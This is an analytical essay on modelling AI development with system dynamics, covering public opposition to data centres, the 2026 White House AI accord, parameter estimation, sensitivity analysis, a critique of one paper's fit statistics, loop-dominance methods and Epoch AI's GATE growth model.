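In the AI Safety Camp model, industry can weaken the response by paying for lobbying, promising to regulate itself so that binding rules seem unnecessary, or redefining "safety" as a set of minor problems. How well these methods work depends on the prevailing public story about AI. If most people see AI as a contest between nations, for example, arguments for a pause lose force. A visible scandal can disrupt all of these methods.

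Lobbying can make an otherwise effective response fail. Suppose k starts at 1, a is 0.5, there is no delay, and a richer industry lowers k by 0.2 for each unit of capability it gains. Capability then stops growing at about 2.4 instead of 2. If the industry lowers k by 0.3 per unit, k drops below a before the gap has closed, and capability never stops growing. Limits are therefore easier to introduce while the industry is small.

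Evidence on how well lobbying works is thin. In one Michigan primary, groups tied to the utility Consumers Energy spent nearly $300,000, an extremely high sum for a small district, to unseat Steve Carra, a Republican state legislator and critic of data centres. Carra won anyway, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*. But lobbying is probably weakest in elections, because voters can see the issue and have strong views on it, whereas the technical details of a bill attract much less attention.

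### Votes against data centres

The American elections of November 2026 provide unusually direct evidence of how grievance becomes regulation. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77 percent of voters opposed data centres, and that citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the measures. Those citizens did not have to persuade a legislature first, which is a step in the path that WillPetillo and colleagues describe.

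Mahoney writes that voters in the other places banned data centres or halted all planned ones. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, describes a more varied set of votes, some of them only advisory.

| Measure | Examples | Probable effect on building |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, Ohio | Moves it elsewhere |
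| Ban above 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Moves large AI sites elsewhere, allows small ones |
| Moratorium on large sites | Communities in Illinois | Delays it or moves it elsewhere |
| Voter approval for projects above $450 million | One community in Wisconsin | Adds delay and a possible veto |
| Advisory question | Communities in Illinois and New Jersey | None directly |

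A developer that one town turns away can try the next. Suppose each refusal delays a project by six months. If a fifth of towns refuse, the average delay is about six weeks. If four fifths refuse, the average project is turned away four times and delayed by two years. The effect of local bans on total construction is therefore small at first and becomes large as bans become common. A model with a single national variable for regulation would not capture this, because it would give each new ban the same effect.

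Refusals seem to be spreading. *Q1 2026*, a report by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found that the number of active opposition groups had more than doubled and that communities were using the same methods to fight projects. Moving a project also gives it new neighbours who may object, which can create a reinforcing loop where each refusal spreads opposition to another town.

The sums involved are large but have not kept rising. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, and 45 worth $68 billion in the second, as TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* reports. For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives about $64 billion of halted investment. This last figure may not be comparable with the others, because cancelling a project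 removes its compute permanently, while delaying it only moves the compute to a later year. The three figures total about $262 billion, almost a third of what the nine largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026, but developers would have spread the money over several years, and many of the projects may still go ahead.

State laws would have more effect than local ones, because a developer could not avoid them by moving to the next town. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026, and Maine's came within one House vote of becoming law. In Ohio, which has more than 200 data centres, 71 percent of residents favoured a temporary ban in an October poll that Trapnell cites. Politicians have an electoral reason to respond. OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) describes a resident who threatened to challenge local commissioners for approving a nearby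 data centre, and then unseated a four-term incumbent. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the governor-elect and senator-elect in Texas both campaigned against data centres. The governor-elect called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet, and the senator-elect for an end to a tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion, but neither has yet carried out these promises.

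Together, these events are a strong reason to include public opposition in a model of data-centre construction. They are weaker evidence for the full loop in the AI Safety Camp model. Organizers told Mahoney that voters complained about utility bills, and campaigners objected to pollution. Companies might satisfy many of these voters by paying for their own power and building cleaner sites, and AI capability would keep growing. Capability also increases through better algorithms, which need no new sites. If half of capability growth came from new compute (an illustrative share), a complete national halt to construction would lower *a* only from 0.5 to 0.25.

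### Concern without a political outlet

National polls measure something closer to the kind of grievance that the AI Safety Camp model describes. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September. In that survey, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

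The poll can slow AI only if politicians act on it, and its results suggest why they might not. Only 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither party. Voters who see no difference between the parties cannot easily reward one for acting. In the model, grievance would be high, but little of it would become political pressure.

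A modeller also cannot determine k from one poll, because k depends on how quickly concern turns into limits, and one poll measures concern at only one time. The modeller would need repeated polls with the same question and a record of the laws that followed.

### The White House Accord

The federal government's response has been quicker than most legislation but much weaker. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House. They agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will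 aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

The time from signing to minimum standards is about four months, well within the two-year limit in the illustrative model. But k, the strength of the response, is probably close to zero so far, because none of these commitments limits compute, training or the release of a model. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor article that calls the accord "nonbinding", and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord would slow capability growth only if a company held back a system because of what its staff or auditors found.

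The accord could indirectly hinder or help regulation. WillPetillo and colleagues warn that voluntary commitments can make binding rules seem unnecessary, which would lower k. The task force that oversees the accord is also supposed to prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). But auditors who already know the companies' systems could help a government respond faster after an incident, which would lower T. The outcome depends largely on whether the auditors report to anyone outside the companies.

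### Rules that help AI grow

In the model so far, regulation only reduces growth. But rules that prevent accidents can also support growth, because accidents can make customers and the public unwilling to accept more AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that governance can steer development as well as slow it, and that failures can undermine public acceptance of further deployment.

In the earlier version without outside finance, the invented industry earns 1.0 per unit of compute and grows by 20 percent a year. Suppose a safety rule costs 5 percent of revenue, which lowers the share spent on new compute from 40 to 35 percent. Growth falls to 15 percent. If customers trust the regulated products more and spend 20 percent more on them, growth rises to 22 percent. Growth is faster with the rule than without it if the added trust raises revenue by more than about 14 percent.

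Nobody seems to have measured how much regulation raises confidence in AI products, and the effect probably varies by rule. A standard for medical chatbots could reassure hospitals, while a limit on the size of training runs would do little for their confidence in existing products. Models should therefore represent safety standards and capability limits separately. Because some safety rules could increase AI sales, people who want AI to slow down cannot assume that every safety law will help, and companies that oppose all regulation may be opposing rules that would benefit them.

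### Rivalry between states

A national limit can also fail because other countries do not adopt it. Companies can move investment abroad, and *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* predicts that investment will flow to applications that regulators treat favourably. Even if companies stay, a government may relax its limits when a rival moves ahead. *From AGI to ASI* argues that sustained rivalry favours technologies that make a group more competitive, whether or not they improve people's lives.

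Suppose two countries each start with a capability of 1, and only the first responds to the danger, with k at 1 and a at 0.5. On its own, its capability would stop rising at 2. But its government also lowers k by 0.1 for each unit by which the rival's capability is ahead. After just under four years, the rival leads by about 5 units, k has fallen to 0.5, and the first country's limits no longer keep up with its growth. Its gap starts to widen again, even though its public is as worried as before.

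*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown in AI development because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage. Leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. The public seems less concerned about competition with China than the president is. Slightly fewer than half of US adults called it highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of human control of AI.

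An agreement between the two countries would remove the reason to relax. If both responded with a k of 1, neither would gain a lead and both would stop at 2. WillPetillo and colleagues built their model to study how governments might reach such an agreement to pause AI. The agreement would still need increasingly strict monitoring, as in Gan's model.

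## Setting the numbers and testing the model

In the small model of limits, whether regulation stops growth depends on k, the rate at which governments respond. Nobody has measured k, but other constants are much easier to find. A utility can state how long a grid connection takes, and a buyer knows what a chip costs. A modeller has to choose a source for each number, then test which ones would change the result if they were wrong.

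### Four sources of numbers

Modelers can measure most of the constants directly in the loops that involve physical things, such as chips, electricity and construction. Delivery records show how long construction takes, invoices show what a chip costs, and meters show how much power it draws.

A modeller can estimate the strength of a link from past data if both of the variables it connects can be observed. This method suits learning curves, the spread of a product and the effect of compute on revenue. It works only if the two variables have sometimes moved separately, which they rarely do in a boom. Suppose the total number of dies ever made has doubled every year while the price of a die has fallen by 20 percent a year. (The numbers in this and the other invented cases are illustrative.) A learning curve with λ at 0.32 fits these data perfectly, but so does an equation in which the price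 falls by 20 percent a year however many dies manufacturers produce. If yearly production then stops growing, the learning curve gives a price fall of 12 percent in the next year and 9 percent in the year after, while the other equation still gives 20 percent in each year. Only the learning curve contains a feedback loop, so data from a steady boom cannot show whether the loop exists.

Expert judgement is often the only source of estimates for political loops, because no country has yet been through the events being modelled. Experts give better answers about things they could observe. For example, a former legislator can give a range for how many months would pass between a serious AI accident and a new law, but not for the strength of the regulation loop. Experts can also be too optimistic about their own work, as Anthropic's engineers probably were about their productivity.

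The last source is calibration, in which the modeller adjusts the remaining constants until the simulation reproduces history. It suits loops whose overall result can be observed without observing each link, such as the one between investors' enthusiasm and spending. However, several sets of constants may reproduce the same history. Suppose the invented industry's compute has grown by 10 percent a year without outside finance. Companies may have added 30 percent of the stock each year and retired 20 percent, or added 15 percent and retired 5 percent. If revenue then disappears, compute halves in about three years in the first case and in more than thirteen in the second. Separately measuring how many chips companies retire would show which case is right, so it makes sense to measure what can be measured before calibrating the rest.

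*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calibrates an economic model to the spending of five technology companies, assuming that they invest only as much as future profits justify. In the model, AI productivity would have to jump by a factor of about 2.7 to justify a rise in yearly investment from $155 billion in 2022 to an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. One adjustable number can always be set to match one target, so the match is not evidence for the model. The result also depends on the assumption about profits. If companies are spending partly to keep up with rivals, the factor of 2.7 overstates what AI will do for productivity.

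### Measured values

Several of the physical and financial constants have published values, though the ranges are wide.

| Quantity | Value | Range or comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle | $381 billion in 2025 | $226 billion in 2024; $755 billion forecast for 2026 | Wachter and Wachter |
| Computing used to train AI systems | Doubled about every 6 months, 2010–2022 | About every 18 months before 2010 | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
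| Capacity of data centres | Has grown about 15 percent a year over the past five years | Nearly 13 percent a year since 2015 | Nachtrieb and Smith |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Has grown about 700-fold since 2019 | Estimates from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Time to build a large data centre | 12 to 24 months | A grid connection takes 2 to 4 years | Allon; Fransoo and co-authors |
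| Wait for tools to expand a chip factory | More than 12 months | AI chips take about 6 months | Fransoo and co-authors |

Two growth rates in the table could both be called "growth of AI compute". The computing used for AI training doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, while the capacity of data centres of every kind has grown by 15 percent. Both figures can be right because they measure different things and because chips do more computing per megawatt each year. A modeller who used the training figure as the growth rate of the industry's whole stock of compute would make the investment loop far too strong.

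The spending figures come from company accounts, but they also need some care. Amazon's total includes warehouses, Microsoft's includes certain leases, and Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years end in the middle of the calendar year. Smaller owners of data centres, such as CoreWeave and xAI, spent about another $38 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter treat all $155 billion spent in 2022 as AI investment, and note that the calibrated productivity jump would be larger if some of it was not. The 2027 figure is their own estimate, since no company has published formal guidance for that year.

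Chip lifetime is harder to measure because most AI chips are still young. Company accounts state a depreciation period, but that is an accounting choice, and a company may use a chip for longer or replace it sooner. Even with the correct lifetime, a model can retire chips too quickly if the stock is growing. The invented industry retires a fifth of its stock every year, which is right for chips that last five years if the stock stays the same size. But if the forecast holds, the five companies will have spent about $1,667 billion from 2022 to 2026, more than two thirds of it in the last two years. If everything they bought lasted exactly five years, they would retire the purchases of 2022 in 2027, worth $155 billion, or 9 percent of the total. A model that retired 20 percent would remove more than twice as much. To avoid this, the modeller can split compute into several stocks by age.

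Hardware price-performance is the amount of computing that a dollar buys. New AI chips gain part of their speed by calculating with less precise numbers, which is good enough for only some tasks. A price-performance series that compares chips at their fastest settings will therefore show more progress than one that compares them on the same task. The modeller should choose the series that matches the kind of computing being modelled.

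### Units, time scales and scores from 0 to 1

A loop strength of 0.3 means nothing without a unit of time. Compute that adds 0.3 of its own level each year grows by 30 percent a year, but if it adds 0.3 each month, it grows 23-fold in a year. The invented industry's compute grows at the rate sr − d. The reinvested share, s, has no unit, while revenue per unit of compute, r, and the retired fraction, d, are both rates per year. With r at 0.5, s at 0.4 and d at 0.2, compute stays constant. A modeller who took r from a quarterly report without converting it to a yearly rate would enter 0.125 and wrongly conclude that the industry was shrinking by 15 percent a year.

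For the same reason, nobody can say whether regulation is stronger than investment until both loops have the same units. In the small model of limits, k and a can be compared because both are rates per year and act on the same gap.

A deeper problem with scores from 0 to 1 is that the maximum brings in an assumption about when people stop getting angrier, which the data may do nothing to support. Suppose that in one model each unit of harm from AI adds 0.2 to public grievance, and each unit of grievance leads to 0.5 new laws a year. In another model the two numbers are 0.4 and 0.25. Both models give 0.1 laws a year for each unit of harm until grievance reaches 1, which takes 5 units of harm in the first model and 2.5 in the second. If harm has stayed below 2.5 units, we can't use records of harms and laws to tell which model is right.

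A modeller can solve this by defining grievance as something observable, such as the share of adults who tell pollsters that AI is developing too quickly, and could then use repeated polls to estimate the two links separately. Researchers are working on more general solutions. The International System Dynamics Conference's *Conference Proceedings* (2026) include an abstract by Meibin Chen and colleagues on estimating hidden social variables from data.

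Capability has the same difficulty when its scale ends at a system that does not exist yet. In the model by WillPetillo and colleagues, 1 stands for full AGI. Two modellers could agree about everything AI has learned to do in the past three years, yet one could describe the progress as a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 and the other as a rise from 0.3 to 0.8. If the same pace continues, AI reaches 1 after another seven and a half years in the first model and after a little more than one year in the second. Past data cannot settle the disagreement, because the modellers disagree about how far AI still is from full AGI. Measuring capability as the share of a fixed list of office tasks that AI can complete avoids this problem, since people can test a system on every task, although a system could complete them all and still fall short of AGI.

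### How much do the numbers matter?

Once the constants have values and ranges, the modeller can do a sensitivity analysis, varying the constants to see how the results change. In the invented industry, let s be 0.4 and d be 0.2, and suppose that r could lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9. Growth then ranges from −8 to +16 percent a year. After ten years, 100 units of compute have become 43 in the worst case and 441 in the best, a tenfold difference, or elevenfold if compute grows continuously instead of in yearly steps. Compute shrinks if r is below 0.5, where the loop's gain is exactly one, and grows if r is above it. An estimate that r is between 0.4 and 0.6 would therefore not be precise enough to tell whether the industry grows.

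The other two constants are uncertain as well.

| What varies (illustrative) | Growth per year | Compute after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: s = 0.4, r = 0.6, d = 0.2 | +4% | 148 |
| r, from 0.3 to 0.9 | −8% to +16% | 43 to 441 |
| s, from 0.3 to 0.5 | −2% to +10% | 82 to 259 |
| d, from 0.3 down to 0.1 | −6% to +14% | 54 to 371 |
| All three together | −21% to +35% | 9 to 2,011 |

Varying one constant at a time changes compute by at most a factor of 10, but varying all three together changes it by a factor of more than 200. This is partly because the model multiplies the reinvested share, s, by revenue per unit, r. Raising s from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 6 percentage points to growth if r is 0.3, and 18 points if r is 0.9. The rest comes from compounding. Over ten years, moderate differences in the growth rate become large differences in the stock of compute.

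The two extremes in the last row are unlikely, because all three constants would have to take their best or worst values at once. In a Monte Carlo simulation like the one Sytsma used for RAND's model, with every value in each range equally likely and the three constants independent, compute shrinks in about 36 percent of runs, and nine runs in ten end between about 29 and 650 units. Roughly half of the variation in growth comes from r, a third from d and an eighth from s, so a modeller who has time to measure only one should measure r.

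The 36 percent depends on ranges that the modeller chose, so it is not the probability that the industry will shrink. It also depends on drawing the constants independently. If companies keep their chips longer when those chips earn more, high values of r will tend to come with low values of d, and extreme results will be more common than in the simulation.

A modeler can also use a large set of runs to work backward from an outcome to the assumptions that produce it. Every run in which compute grows by more than 20 percent a year has an r above 0.6, so anyone who expects such growth is assuming at least that much revenue. In *Identifying scenarios of interest under deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel, Auping and van den End (2026) propose this approach for economic scenarios. They sample many combinations of uncertain conditions and identify those that lead to outcomes policymakers care about, instead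 of picking a few scenarios in advance.

Changing a model's equations can affect its results more than changing its constants. Revenue is proportional to compute in every run, so no value of r in the table makes growth speed up, but raising the exponent q above 1 would. In *Exploring Loop and Parameters Influence using Sensitivity Analysis with Explanatory Model Analysis*, Duggan, Howley and colleagues vary both, switching whole loops on and off in the same set of runs in which they change the constants. They then train a machine-learning model to predict the results and examine which constants and loops its predictions depend on.

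The AI Safety Camp team has not yet done a sensitivity analysis, because it lacked time and suitable tools. This is a serious gap in a model whose constants come mostly from judgement. WillPetillo and colleagues plan to do one, and say that a result which holds only for very precise settings would point to a modelling error. That is often true, but such a result can also come from a threshold in the system. The invented industry shrinks at r = 0.49 and grows at r = 0.51 because its gain crosses one between those values. The team's own small model of capacity and limits has a similar threshold where k equals a. If a result is fragile, the modeller should first look for a threshold of this kind.

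### Units and extreme conditions

The easiest test is to check the units in every equation, which most system dynamics software can do automatically. In the investment equation, outside finance, reinvested revenue and retirements are all amounts of money per year, so the modeller can add and subtract them. An equation that added a lobbying budget in dollars to a level of concern in percent would fail the test. In a model where every variable runs from 0 to 1 and has no unit, the test cannot detect any errors.

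Unit errors also occur in the interpretation of results. *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact* (Moosavihaghighi) models AI investment, wealth, unemployment and inequality in the United States. It reports that AI investment rose from about $3.8 billion in 2000 to $104 billion in 2024, and gives the annual growth rate as 105 percent. The correct rate is about 15 percent; growth of 105 percent a year would have taken investment past $100 quadrillion by 2024. The 105 percent figure appears to be the total growth, some 2,640 percent, divided by 25 years.

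The correct rates also weaken one of the paper's main claims, that AI investment is growing much faster than the economy. In the projection, investment grows only 3.5 percent a year, reaching $152 billion in 2035, while the paper puts the economy's average growth at about 3 percent.

Next, the modeller sets inputs to extreme values and checks that the results remain possible. If companies earn nothing and investors pay nothing, compute should decline towards zero and never fall below it. If power is unlimited, companies should build exactly as many data centres as they want. The published version of DNV's construction rule fails this second test.

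A well-known practice model shows how such an error can persist. In it, yeast cells multiply and produce alcohol, which slows their growth and finally kills them. The equation for births contains the factor 1.1 − 0.1A, where A is the alcohol level, so births become negative once A passes 11. Setting alcohol to a very high level would have revealed the flaw immediately. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, noticed it but kept it so that they could compare their results with earlier analyses of the same model.

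Moosavihaghighi also reports an "extreme condition test", but it only doubles and halves the inputs. Doubling AI investment is hardly extreme, since the five large technology companies expect to do it in a single year. A harder test would set AI investment to zero and check that AI stops replacing workers. Social dissatisfaction and the loss of jobs to AI both increased whether the inputs were doubled or halved. That could be right if some middle level of AI is best for workers, but the paper does not explain the result.

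### Fit to history

A modeller can also start the simulation in the past and compare its results with what happened. Moosavihaghighi did this for 2000 to 2024. The measure is the root mean square percentage error, which is calculated by squaring each year's percentage error, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Errors of 1, 2 and 3 percent in three years would give 2.2 percent.

| Variable | Error | Theil's U |
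|---|---|---|
| AI investment | 2.14% | 0.0082 |
| Wealth | 1.42% | 0.0039 |
| Unemployment rate | 2.83% | 0.0086 |
| Income inequality | 0.22% | 0.0012 |

These errors are very small, and the paper calls the investment forecast "highly reliable". How strongly they support the model depends on how hard the data were to match.

Inequality was easy to match because the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all, rose only from 0.411 to 0.447. If it rose steadily, a constant value could have matched it with an error of about 2.5 percent. The model's error is smaller than that, but a straight line's might be too.

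AI investment was harder to match because it rose 27-fold. But the model has at least 12 constants, the number Moosavihaghighi later changes for one policy scenario, as well as starting values and possibly hand-drawn curves. The 25 yearly values in each series are far from independent, because when a quantity grows smoothly, each value can be roughly predicted from the previous ones. Three numbers, the speed, ceiling and midpoint, define an entire S-shaped curve. A model with a dozen adjustable constants can therefore follow such a series closely even if its loops are wrong.

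The model fits unemployment almost too well. American unemployment rose to nearly 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis and jumped again during the pandemic in 2020. The model's loops cover automation, skills, wages and government policy, none of which explains the financial crisis or the pandemic. To follow both peaks with an error under 3 percent, the simulation must have taken them from an outside input or used smoothed data. The paper does not include the equations, so readers cannot tell which.

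The reported values of Theil's U don't appear to compare the model with a simpler forecast, so they add less than the paper's description suggests. The paper says the statistic compares the model with a naive forecast that next year will be the same as this year. By that definition, 0.0082 would mean that the model's error was less than 1 percent of the naive forecast's. With investment growing by 15 percent a year, the naive forecast would be about 13 percent too low, so the model's error would have to be around 0.1 percent, but it is 2.14 percent. The reported values look more like another version of the statistic, which divides the error by the combined size of the two series and so comes to roughly half the percentage error. For inequality, half of 0.22 percent is 0.0011, and the paper reports 0.0012.

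A stronger test would be to set the constants using data up to 2018, predict 2019 to 2024, and check whether the model predicts those years more accurately than a simple growth curve. Moosavihaghighi does not report such a test, and the sensitivity results are available only on request.

Later spending data allow a rough test of the model's forecast. The model projects $152 billion of AI investment in 2035, but the five companies in Wachter and Wachter's data spent $381 billion in 2025 alone. Some of that paid for warehouses and ordinary computing. Subtracting everything they spent in 2022 still leaves $226 billion. The two sources may define AI investment differently, so the gap is not an exact forecasting error, though Moosavihaghighi's definition does include infrastructure. Although the model reproduces 24 years of data to within about 2 percent, it has investment levelling off just when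 actual investment began to grow rapidly.

A good fit also provides little evidence about the policies for which Moosavihaghighi built the model. In one scenario, the government taxes AI and retrains workers. To represent this, Moosavihaghighi lowers the effect of automation on jobs from 0.018 to 0.012, raises the redistribution rate from 0.020 to 0.035, changes ten other constants and adds four new ones. Unemployment and inequality then fall. Historical data could not test these changes, because the policies did not exist, and with 16 changes at once nobody can tell which of them helped. The paper also gives two different Gini coefficients for 2035 in the scenario it recommends, 0.37 in one table and 0.42 in another.

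The 2.14 percent figure shows that the model can reproduce past data, which rules out some gross errors, but it does not show that the model has the right feedback loops. The policy conclusions depend almost entirely on the constants that Moosavihaghighi chose for each scenario.

### Cutting a loop

Fit to history compares results. To find out what produces them, a modeller can disable one loop and run the simulation again.

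In the earlier version of the invented industry, which grows by 50 percent a year (with r at 0.5), companies reinvest 40 percent of their revenue, and investors supply three units for every unit by which revenue rose over the past year. If the modeller removes the investors, growth stops immediately because reinvested revenue only just replaces the retired chips. If the modeller keeps the investors but removes reinvestment, compute rises from 100 to 130 and then 149 units, stalls in the third year and then declines. The growth needs both loops, so it makes no sense to attribute a percentage of it to each one.

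To test one loop alone, the modeller has to cut a link that no other loop uses, which here is the link from revenue growth to investors' money. Holding revenue constant would disable both loops, because both run through revenue. The modeller also has to decide how to set investors' money once the link is cut. Setting it to zero represents a crash, while holding it at 50 units a year represents investors who invest the same amount however revenue changes.

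This test can reveal a loop that has no effect on the model's results. If removing public opposition from a model of data centres changes nothing, then either opposition does not matter or its constants are too small to affect the results. The modeller should know which before drawing conclusions about protest.

### Which loop dominates, and when

Cutting loops one by one becomes laborious in a large model, and it does not show when the balance between them shifts. The method called Loops That Matter calculates this during an ordinary run. Schoenberg and colleagues begin with the links. The score of the link from x to z is

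link score = |Δₓz / Δz| × the sign of (Δₓz / Δx)

Here Δz is the actual change in z over one time step, and Δₓz is the change that would have occurred if only x had changed. In their example, z = 2x + y. When x rises from 5 to 7 and y from 4 to 5, z rises from 14 to 19. The change in x alone would have raised z by 4, so the link from x scores 4/5 and the link from y scores 1/5.

The score of a link between a flow and a stock is the flow divided by the stock's net flow, with a minus sign for outflows. A loop's score is the product of its links' scores, and its share is that score divided by the sum of the absolute values of all loops' scores. Schoenberg and colleagues call a loop or group of loops dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change across all the connected stocks.

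In the invented industry with additions of 30 units and retirements of 20, the net flow is 10 units. The reinforcing loop has a score of 3 and the balancing loop has a score of −2, so their shares of the total absolute score are 60 and 40 percent.

Schoenberg and colleagues tried the method on a version of the Bass model in which one person out of a million has adopted at the start and everyone else learns by word of mouth. The reinforcing loop's share falls from 53.5 percent at time 9.5 to 48.8 percent at time 9.625, and the balancing loop dominates from then on. The change comes when half the market has adopted and adoption is fastest, as earlier analysts had worked out by hand. For an AI product, this would be the point at which a shortage of potential customers starts to matter more than recommendations from existing ones.

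A loop's share describes its part in what is happening now, though, not what would happen if someone strengthened it. In another of their examples, a factory's inventory and workforce oscillate. A loop through both causes the swings, and a smaller loop, in which managers adjust the workforce towards its target, dampens them. When hiring and firing took longer, the smaller loop's share increased, but the swings became larger and lasted longer.

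The original scores also depend on how the modeller draws the flows. In the earlier example of S-shaped growth, good sites run short and compute levels off at 500 units. The original formula gives the reinforcing loop a share of 59 percent at 100 units, 55 percent at 250 and just over 50 percent near the ceiling, so the loop stays dominant even though growth slows after 250. If the modeller instead compares how much each loop changes the yearly growth, the reinforcing loop's share falls to exactly half at 250, where the slowdown begins. Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein (2023), in *Improving Loops that Matter*, changed the formula for flows to remove this dependence. The change also deals with a related fault that made scores enormous as a stock approached equilibrium.

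The 2019 method gives every loop a score of zero at equilibrium. An industry that adds 20 units and retires 20 would seem to have no active loops, even though a small change in revenue would make it grow or shrink. The method is also of little use when outside inputs drive the results. In Gan's model of a pause, compute doubles every six months regardless of what else happens, so loop scores can't explain its growth.

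Small models take little computing time to analyse. Schoenberg and colleagues analysed Forrester's market growth model, which has ten stocks, in less than a second. They had not yet examined the method's performance on models with hundreds of stocks and millions of loops.

A single run shows which loop dominates for one set of constants, but a different loop may dominate for another set. Sytsma dealt with this in RAND's model by counting how many of the 100-fold leads each loop had produced. In *Integrating Loops That Matter into Scenario Discovery for System Dynamics Models*, Van der Wolf, Auping and colleagues (2026) do something similar with loop scores. They run a small epidemic model many times, group the runs by outcome and compare the order in which loops become dominant in each group. These sequences helped explain why the outcomes differed, but the researchers have yet to try the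 approach on a larger model. In an AI model, it could show whether most simulated busts begin when investors lose confidence or when too many data centres open at once.

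## How these models differ from economic growth simulators

In the system dynamics models described so far, booms can turn into busts because companies and investors act on information that is sometimes wrong. A growth simulator usually excludes such mistakes by assuming that whoever decides on investment picks the best possible course. It calculates output from a production function, an equation that relates inputs such as labour and machines to the goods and services they produce. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), which anyone can run in a web browser, applies this approach to AI in detail.

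Economic growth simulators can also have feedback loops, as GATE does, so feedback loops don't distinguish the two kinds of model. GATE has seven stocks: the workforce, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, computing hardware, the efficiency of new hardware, the efficiency of software, the size of the largest training run, and effective compute. Its main loop is reinforcing, since investment in AI raises output and higher output pays for more investment. Economists have also borrowed directly from system dynamics. Cunningham and colleagues use separate symbols for stocks and flows in their diagrams of AI progress, and cite a 1986 paper by the system dynamicist George Richardson as the reason.

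### How GATE works

The loop begins with spending on hardware, hardware research and software research. A dollar of hardware initially performs about a billion billion calculations a year, and 30 percent of the hardware stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Better software raises the effective compute of every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only chips bought later.

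Research raises the efficiency of new hardware, H, according to

growth rate of H = θ × R^λ / H^φ

where R is yearly research spending and θ sets the overall pace. With the default values (λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.077), doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10 percent, and each tenfold improvement in H slows it by about 16 percent. Progress also slows as H approaches a ceiling, by default 100,000 times its starting value. Software follows an equation of the same form.

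Effective compute then determines which tasks AI can do. Extra training compute has no effect until it passes a threshold, after which each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, until it can do them all. In a hypothetical case where AI could do 10 percent of tasks at the threshold and needed a million times as much compute to do them all, each tenfold increase would add 15 points. The invented industry's capability follows a similar rule, gaining 10 points with every doubling. In GATE, using more compute while a system is running can also replace some training. In one of Epoch AI's examples, using 100 times as much compute per task extends a system's abilities as far as ten times as much training would.

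The compute left over from training runs "digital workers", which do the tasks that AI has learned. GATE combines all tasks into a single quantity of labour:

labour = (average of xᵖ over all tasks)^(1/p)

Here x is the amount of work done on each task, by people or AI, and p is −0.65 by default. A negative p makes the tasks complements, so the tasks with the least work done limit how much the others add to output. By default, output is proportional to labour^0.65 × capital^0.35.

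Partial automation has large effects in GATE because of these equations. Suppose AI did half of all tasks in unlimited quantities, while the stock of ordinary capital stayed the same. If the displaced workers stopped working, output would double, because the remaining tasks would still limit it. If they moved to the remaining tasks, as GATE assumes by default, output would roughly triple.

The economy consumes part of this output and invests the rest, which closes the loop.

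### The planner

A single imaginary planner makes every decision. Each year, the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, hardware and the two kinds of research, and divides compute between training and use. The planner aims to maximize the total satisfaction that people get from consumption over time. By default, the planner discounts future satisfaction by 5 percent a year, and an extra dollar counts for less as people get richer.

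In the standard version, the planner has perfect foresight and knows from the start how much compute each task will require and how much each dollar of research will achieve. Epoch AI's software represents the plan as five choices a year for 160 years, or 800 numbers, and adjusts them all together until it finds no further improvement. It then reports the first 80 years.

A system dynamics model calculates this year's investment from what people in the model know this year. In GATE, an economic growth simulator, a planner can base investment in 2025 on what AI will be able to do in 2045, so it spends heavily on hardware long before AI produces much.

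Adjustment costs stop the planner from buying all the hardware at once. If hardware purchases in one year equal a fraction x of the existing stock, their price rises by the factor

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

where a and χ set how steeply costs rise. With a = 1 and χ = 3 (illustrative values), adding 30 percent to the stock in a year costs 1.33 times the normal price per unit, adding 100 percent costs 2.33 times as much, and adding 300 percent costs seven times as much.

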